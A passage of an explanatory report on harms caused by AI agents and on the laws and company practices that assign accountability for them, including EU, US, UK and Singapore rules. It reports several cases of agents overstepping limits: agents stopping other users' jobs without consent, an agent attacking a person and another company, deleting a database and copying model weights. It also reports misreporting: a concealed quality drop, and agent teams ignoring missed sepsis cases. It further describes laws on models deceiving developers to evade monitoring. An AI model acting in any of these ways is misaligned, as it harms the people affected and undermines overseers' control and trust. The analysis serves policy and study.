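Society can also be harmed when agents do different things, if each one serves only its own user. Paliskara and colleagues tested this in four simulated settings with 77 scenarios and up to five models. In each scenario, several people wanted more of a shared resource than was available. Either one agent, the coordinator, acted for everybody, or each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other.

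The table gives results for three of the settings, with Claude Opus 5 before the slash and Claude Sonnet 5 after it.

| Shared resource | What counts as success | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Share of the best achievable value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| A queue for merging code before a release, 4 users | Share of the best achievable value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
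| A fully booked clinic with urgent callers | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked a trip together, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met this request about twice as often as the teams did.

The reasons differed between settings. In the computing-budget setting, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so the total score can rise at the expense of someone who did not consent.

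In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages (81.0% against 69.5% in comparable runs), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always received the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it hadn't read the message before paying.

The remedies that worked were just as specific. With a team lead told to put the most valuable jobs first, Claude teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. In the clinic, firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day raised success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. For group orders, giving a lead control of payment worked no better than rerunning the failed cases. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed runs with Opus 5, compared with 46% for a rerun alone.

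The researchers designed these simulations to create competition, so the results don't show how often real users' agents interfere with each other. Claude models judged whether agents had consented, and the researchers didn't check those judgements against human ones. The coordinator also knows every patient's or researcher's business, which a single agent often couldn't in real life. If patients' agents come from rival companies, nobody could appoint a lead agent. However, a clinic or shop controls its own booking page, so it could add a check for unread messages.

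### Teams in which no agent feels responsible

Such losses also have causes other than conflicting users. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent working alone with teams of agents given a single shared job. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between meeting the cost limit and saving the lives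 of patients who would never use the agents themselves.

Teams of agents gave more weight to money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 and only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

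Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of bystanders to be less likely to help when others are present. Each programmer agent wrote its own part, and often none of them ran the finished program on patient data. When an agent noticed that the program missed sick patients, it was more likely than an agent working alone to ignore the problem, excuse it or leave it to someone else.

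Across all models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than the team. The gap shrank to 4 points when the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This is strong but indirect evidence that these behaviours explain the gap, since the researchers observed them and didn't assign them at random. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one model.

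Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, increased the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points. The two together were also the most reliable remedy in the news task, though with Opus 4.6 the team remained 8 points below the single agent.

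The two goals conflicted by design, so a team that caught more sepsis also spent more on treatment. The study uses the single agent's choice as its standard, which is reasonable when a missed case is fatal but would need separate justification in other settings. It also tested only Claude models.

### Decisions nobody can trace

When several agents contribute to a harmful decision, the person affected may not be able to find out which one was at fault. Suppose a letting agency's agent rejects an applicant because of a low score from a screening company. The screening company's agent based the score on a summary by a search agent, which had confused two people with the same name. The agency kept only the score, the screening company kept only the summary, and the search agent's program deleted the pages it had read. Each company can truthfully say it acted on what it received. The applicant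 can't prove the mistake, so the next agency gets the same score.

This accountability gap grows with the number of companies involved. If each of three companies independently has a 90% chance of keeping a usable record, the chance that all three do is only 73%. Bryan and colleagues recommend giving every agent its own identifier, so that the log shows which agent took which action. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi and colleagues add that the logs should cover every stage of the work and reveal any tampering. But a complete log doesn't help the tenant unless someone is required to show it to her and has the power to change the decision.

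Two incidents involving Shambaugh illustrate the difference. After the agent attacked him, the news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to him. The site admitted this, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers knew whom to blame, and the site had a reputation to lose. The agent's operator, by contrast, remained anonymous and had switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

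Shambaugh wants platforms to enforce rules that tie every agent to a responsible operator. Such rules would have helped him, whatever liability the law then imposed. They could also expose people who have good reasons to publish software anonymously, though a platform could reduce this problem by keeping operators' names confidential until someone shows evidence of harm. An operator who runs an open model on a private computer might ignore the rules.

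Agents' work is in one respect easier to record than an office's, because agents exchange their messages as text. Srinivasan and colleagues had every agent's transcript, so they could tell which agents had noticed missed sepsis cases and left them to others. A hospital that used such a team of agents would have to keep the transcripts for as long as it used the team, since a patient might learn of a missed diagnosis only years later.

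## What laws, public bodies and companies require

The laws that cover a hospital determine whether it has to keep its agents' transcripts, report a missed diagnosis or compensate the patient. Some laws apply after an attack, some once a person has been hurt, and others when people in similar positions get different results. A failure that meets none of these conditions may create no legal duty for anyone, however much the people affected lose.

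### Reporting incidents in the European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has its strictest rules for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, score borrowers or help to run a power grid. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires their providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty to report depends on the harm, and the definition doesn't mention attackers.

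Providers normally have 15 days to report an incident after they learn of it. They have 10 days if someone dies, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or breaks EU law in a way that harms people in several member states.

Unequal treatment can count as a breach of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives as examples a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of certain backgrounds. The second is a quality-of-service harm. But the draft limits reports to significant interference with rights on a large scale, so one unfair rejection would not qualify. The reporting deadline also runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident, which may never happen if the provider never compares its results by group.

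Harm also counts when it results from a person's decision based on the system's output, as when a doctor relies on a wrong analysis of a scan. The draft makes an exception for unexpected errors by users, but a provider could hardly call it unexpected when a user approves a harmful action without reading the request, since Anthropic has reported that users approve more than 90% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

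Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but a month earlier the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk and what their makers must do. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

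The amendment does not change the date Article 73 takes effect. But under the amendment, the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. On a plain reading, the provider of a hiring agent sold today has no duty to report under Article 73, and the provider of one sold in November 2027 and never redesigned may never have one. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

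Article 55 of the EU's AI Act also already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Enforcement began in August 2026. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights to an outside system, which can happen without an attacker.

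OpenAI told the AI Office about the July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since.

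Europe's cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, also covers incidents that involve no attacker. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, which is close to Microsoft's definition of a security failure. If a hospital's agent deletes patient records and severely disrupts care, the hospital has to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the notification.

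Under the European Commission's draft, a power company covered by both NIS2 and the AI Act reports an outage under NIS2 and reports only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. In one of the draft's examples, a system that decides whose electricity to cut during a shortage uses a proxy for household income, so poor districts lose power first.

A provider that investigates an incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft counts software updates and changes to log files as such alterations. Security teams usually try to repair a flaw at once, so they will need to tell the authorities first.

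### Who pays for the damage

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive can provide compensation, which a report to an authority does not. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start forward by a day from the original "after 9 December". A European Parliament summary explains that the directive extends the meaning of "product" to software. Injured people no longer have to prove negligence, only that the product was defective and caused the harm, according to a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages*.

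The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. A family might therefore recover the cost if an agent deleted its photographs. Companies can't claim, so a firm in PocketOS's position could not recover anything for its production database.

The directive doesn't cover lost money alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. A European whose agent bought eggs for $31 without permission would get no compensation under the directive. Neither would a job applicant whom an agent rejected because of her name, since a missed interview is neither an injury nor damage to property.

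A victim's claim changes little if an attacker was involved. The law firm Reed Smith notes that weak cybersecurity or missing security updates can themselves make a product defective. Under Article 13 of the directive, an outsider's act does not reduce the maker's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. A patient who receives a wrong dose can therefore claim compensation whether the pharmacy's agent misread the prescription or an intruder exploited a flaw in the agent.

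US law is less certain. Qi and colleagues compare two companies whose models cause harm. The first had no guardrails and could be liable. The second followed best practice, but users bypassed its guardrails, and a court might decide that this broke the causal link between the company and the harm. It could also argue that the industry has no settled best practice against such attacks. An American victim may therefore have a weaker claim against the maker because a third person meant harm, though Qi and colleagues call this area of law murky.

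The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, but later withdrew it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it would have required proof of fault, but it would also have covered purely financial losses and let companies claim compensation. Incidents with agents have revived the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and argues for new rules.

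The European Parliament is divided over AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green MEP who said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison works for physical injuries, but the Product Liability Directive already covers those. Supporters of a second law have to show why an agent's maker should also pay when the only damage is a lost sale or a wrong purchase. That is harder because courts in many countries also limit claims for purely financial loss caused by other products.

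### Incident laws in California and New York

Two American states require developers of the most advanced models to report what both call critical safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
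- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

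Only the first kind typically involves an attacker, and the fourth requires no injury. The fourth comes closest to covering GPT-6 Astra's concealed drop in quality, but OpenAI could argue that poor work on coding tasks doesn't show a higher risk of catastrophe. A deleted company database falls far below the thresholds. The definition doesn't cover discrimination, however many people it affects.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but gives developers less time to report, only 72 hours. The shorter deadline helps when there is an attack, because others may need to defend themselves quickly. It is less suitable for slow failures, which developers may need weeks of data to detect.

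### Discrimination law and automated hiring

American law against discrimination at work applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. It recognises claims of disparate treatment, where the employer intends to treat people differently, and disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice shuts out one group more than another without good reason, even if nobody intended it. Most failures of hiring agents fit disparate impact.

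*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software company can be liable as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let his disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent (in the legal sense of acting on their behalf). In May 2025, she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

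The theory matters because one supplier may screen applicants for thousands of employers. If only employers could be liable, an applicant rejected everywhere would have to sue them one at a time, and each lawsuit would cover only one employer's small share of the rejections.

In 1978, American agencies adopted a rule of thumb for deciding whether a difference in results deserves attention. Under this rule, selecting one group at less than four-fifths the rate of another counts as evidence of adverse impact. GPT-3.5-turbo showed a gap of 2.1 percentage points between White-sounding and Black-sounding names. That gap passes if an employer invites 30% of one group and 27.9% of the other, a ratio of 0.93, but fails if it invites 5% and 2.9%, a ratio of 0.58. An agent's bias can therefore become legally suspect without changing, only because the employer has fewer places.

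Enforcement has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact claims low priority. Applicants can still sue, but usually only the employer or its supplier has the evidence they need.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required the makers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. The company xAI challenged it in court, and the US Department of Justice joined xAI's side in April 2026. According to LawFuel, the department argued that provisions meant to promote diversity classified people by protected characteristics and so violated equal protection. A federal magistrate judge then suspended enforcement.

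Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that it covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's pending challenge delays it. It eliminates the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports, and also drops the yearly impact assessments.

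Use of the tool, rather than unequal treatment, therefore now triggers Colorado's law. The law firm Proskauer advises employers to identify which of their tools for hiring, promotion and pay the law covers, and what notices, records and reviews they will need. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

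Discrimination is still illegal under the older laws, but the new law drops the yearly examination of their systems that the 2024 act would have required of companies. An applicant learns that a tool was involved in a decision about her, but that notice doesn't show how the tool treats other groups. She would still need a comparison like the one in *Mobley*, and the new law gives her no right to sue for it.

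### Federal work on agent standards

CAISI, the US government body that also ran the hijacking tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to help industry develop voluntary standards for secure agents that can work with each other. In January, it had asked for public comments on how to secure agents. The request covered prompt injection and tampered models, as well as agents that harm security with no hostile input, for instance because they pursue the wrong objective.

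A programme whose purpose mentions "security" covers some accidents, such as an agent publishing a password while trying to finish its job. It would not cover an agent that gives Tamil speakers worse service, because that doesn't compromise any system's security.

### Britain and Singapore

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the move as a way to protect people from those who would use AI against them, and said the institute's work would not change.

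Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. People in Britain kept their legal protection, since the Equality Act still prohibits discrimination and the AI Security Institute was never a regulator. But they lost the prospect of a skilled public body testing for bias. The AI Security Institute examines leading models, sometimes before release, while an equality regulator that receives a complaint afterwards has much less information to start from.

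Narrowing the institute's focus is defensible, because a body with a few hundred staff can't test everything and few others can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. But another public body would then need to test for bias with similar access to the models, and the announcement didn't create one. The new name is also partly misleading, because the institute still studies models that evade human control, which can happen without an attacker.

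Singapore took a broader approach in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026. The framework lists erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems as risks of agents. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do before they deploy it, make named people accountable, build in technical controls, and tell users enough to use the agent responsibly. The list includes the problem of the Singaporean calendar user with a 1:00 meeting, but the framework is voluntary, so she couldn't use it to force her employer to change the schedule.

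The table compares the triggers. "Attacker needed" asks whether the law or policy applies only when someone meant harm.

| Law or policy | Trigger | Attacker needed | Unequal treatment | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm involving a high-risk system | No | Covered on a large scale | Formally in force, but the high-risk rules start in 2027 and 2028 |
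| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with one of the most powerful models | No | Covered if it breaches fundamental rights | In force |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Significant loss of availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality | No | Not covered | In force |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury, property damage or private data loss from a defect | No | Not covered | Applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
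| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, some deaths and injuries, or dangerous deception by a model | Typically only for weights | Not covered | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | As in California | Not covered | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| US employment discrimination law | Different treatment or different results | No | Covered | In force, with less federal enforcement |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Use of an automated tool in an important decision | No | Notices and review, but no duty to prevent it | Starts 1 January 2027 unless delayed |
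| UK AI Security Institute | None (it does research) | No | Excluded from its focus | Operating |
| Singapore's framework | None (it gives advice) | No | Covered | Voluntary |

Almost none of these rules require an attacker, so the distinction between accidents and attacks matters less in these laws than in engineering. The bigger gap is that small financial losses, wasted hours and somewhat worse service seldom trigger the rules, even when they affect a great many people.

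### Who owns a failure inside a company

A legal duty achieves little if no employee is responsible for meeting it. Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models addresses this by requiring providers to assign four responsibilities for systemic risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment.

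Suppose an agent could break out of a test and enter another company's systems. The head of research could own this risk and decide how to isolate the tests and when to stop them. A risk officer could support that work and monitor whether it gets done. Auditors who had no part in the tests could check the work, and a board committee could oversee all of them. These roles are the same whether the agent escapes on its own or an outsider manipulates it.

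The Code requires providers to always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Unequal service isn't one of them, and the Code doesn't apply to the many firms that only buy agents, so each company has to decide who is responsible for ordinary failures.

It is safer to make one person responsible for an agent whatever goes wrong, with the right to call on both the security team and the responsible AI team. If attacks belong to one team and accidents to the other, it is unclear who should respond when the agent fails, because nobody knows the cause yet. If a pharmacy's agent starts sending out wrong doses at night, the person on duty needs one number to call, and the first job is to stop the agent.

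That person will rarely notice slow harms, though. A gap in service between groups triggers no alert, so someone also has to compare service across the groups on a fixed date and have the authority to delay a release if the gap is too large.

### Bug bounties and reports without an attacker

Outsiders often find failures first. They can report security flaws through the well-established practice of responsible disclosure, and many companies pay them rewards, called bug bounties.

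Bug bounties are poorly suited to harm that occurs without an attacker. When Google started a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025, it offered rewards for attacks that make a system change a victim's account or data. It directed people to report problems with the content of a model's answers through the feedback button in the product. Google reasoned that fixing such problems requires analyzing trends across many reports, whereas a bounty rewards one person for one flaw. OpenAI went further in March 2026 with a bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, including some harmful actions by agents.

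Google's reasoning is sound for unequal service, because a single conversation can't demonstrate it. It is weaker for an agent that deletes files, since one report can reveal the hazard. But reviewers at bounty programmes expect to reproduce a problem. If an accident happens in one run out of 1,000, a reviewer who tries 20 times has a 2% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999²⁰) and may close an accurate report as unconfirmed. A better reporting form would ask for the log, the agent's permissions and the state of the files beforehand, so the company could recreate the situation.

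A company keeps a security vulnerability quiet until it has a fix, because publishing it would help attackers. When a safety failure involves a shared test database, early publication mostly helps other users disconnect theirs. But publication could also help attackers if anyone can cause the accident on purpose, as with an invoice layout that makes an agent pay twice.

People who never used the product have the least access to these channels. They may not know which company's agent affected them, and the company may not know whom to tell. Notification can go badly even when a large company has identified the victim, as shown by OpenAI's 84-day delay and its e-mail to a public inbox in Australia.

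### One control that serves both aims, and two conflicts

Narrow permissions, such as barring the personnel agent from processing dismissals, protect against both accidents and attacks. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, writes that current best practice is "to assume that the model will misbehave" and to limit the damage it can do. He applies this to ordinary use too, because nobody can fully predict how a model will respond, even to inputs that resemble its training data.

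A control that improves both safety and security is easy to fund, since a manager can justify paying for it from either budget. But it makes agents less convenient for users, who have to approve more actions or do without some features.

Explanations, by contrast, can help users and attackers at the same time. Suppose a company's agent holds any invoice over $5,000 from a supplier it has known for less than 30 days. If the agent explains this rule, an honest new supplier knows to send proof of the order or wait, but a fraudster will send an invoice for $4,900 instead. If the agent says only that it can't process the invoice, the fraudster learns less, but the honest supplier may wait for weeks without knowing why, or wrongly suspect discrimination.

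Keeping the limit secret gives less protection than it seems to, because the fraudster can search for it. If he knows only that it lies between $0 and $10,000, he can send an invoice for $5,000, then keep trying the middle of the remaining range. Ten invoices narrow the limit down to a range of about $10 (10,000 / 2¹⁰). But the company may notice, because ten odd invoices from one new supplier are suspicious. Hiding the exact number is therefore useful mainly if somebody watches for probing.

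A reasonable compromise is to tell each person the main reason in their case and how to contest it, but leave out exact thresholds. The program can keep the full rule and the data in a log for auditors. This works for the supplier, who needs to know that the account is too new but not that the limit is $5,000. It works less well when the person wants to dispute the threshold itself. An applicant who believes that a cut-off score shuts out older people needs to know the score, and a court can order the employer to disclose it under conditions that keep it from the public.

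Tests for unequal service create a second conflict, because a company needs data on people's race or disability to compare results, and thieves could steal that data. The EU used to allow only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. The Official Journal of the European Union's July 2026 text extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may process the data only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. A company can further reduce the risk of theft by testing only on volunteers and deleting the records afterwards.

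### What organisations do after a failure

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied how organisations and others reportedly responded to AI failures. They used a language model to extract the responses from 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article, in three incident collections. They could classify the responses in 6,893 entries.

The classification extends an existing MIT taxonomy of measures that reduce AI risks with four categories that the articles required: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. The added categories account for 37% to 42% of all labels, depending on the collection, and at least one of them appears in more than three-quarters of the classified entries. A list of good practices therefore leaves out much of what happens after a failure, such as lawsuits,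 suspended products, compensation and public denials.

The user of an AI system, rather than its maker, sometimes bears the consequences of its errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Popchanovska and colleagues discuss, two American lawyers filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The court fined the lawyers and their firm. The fine is fair if professionals should check their sources, but it gives the maker no direct reason to reduce false citations.

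Popchanovska and colleagues regard denial as harmful because it protects a reputation while delaying the feedback that regulators and courts need to remove the hazard. This is often true, but some denials are correct, and TV4's denial that an AI agent deleted its reality show may well be one of them. Classifying responses isn't enough to distinguish correct denials from harmful ones without evidence about the failure itself.

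Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that their study records only what the press reported, so it doesn't establish that a promised repair took place or worked. An article from the first day of coverage will also miss later repairs.

A company can test its own fix by recreating the accident and running it again with the fix in place, much as the control sessions did for the Replit deletion.
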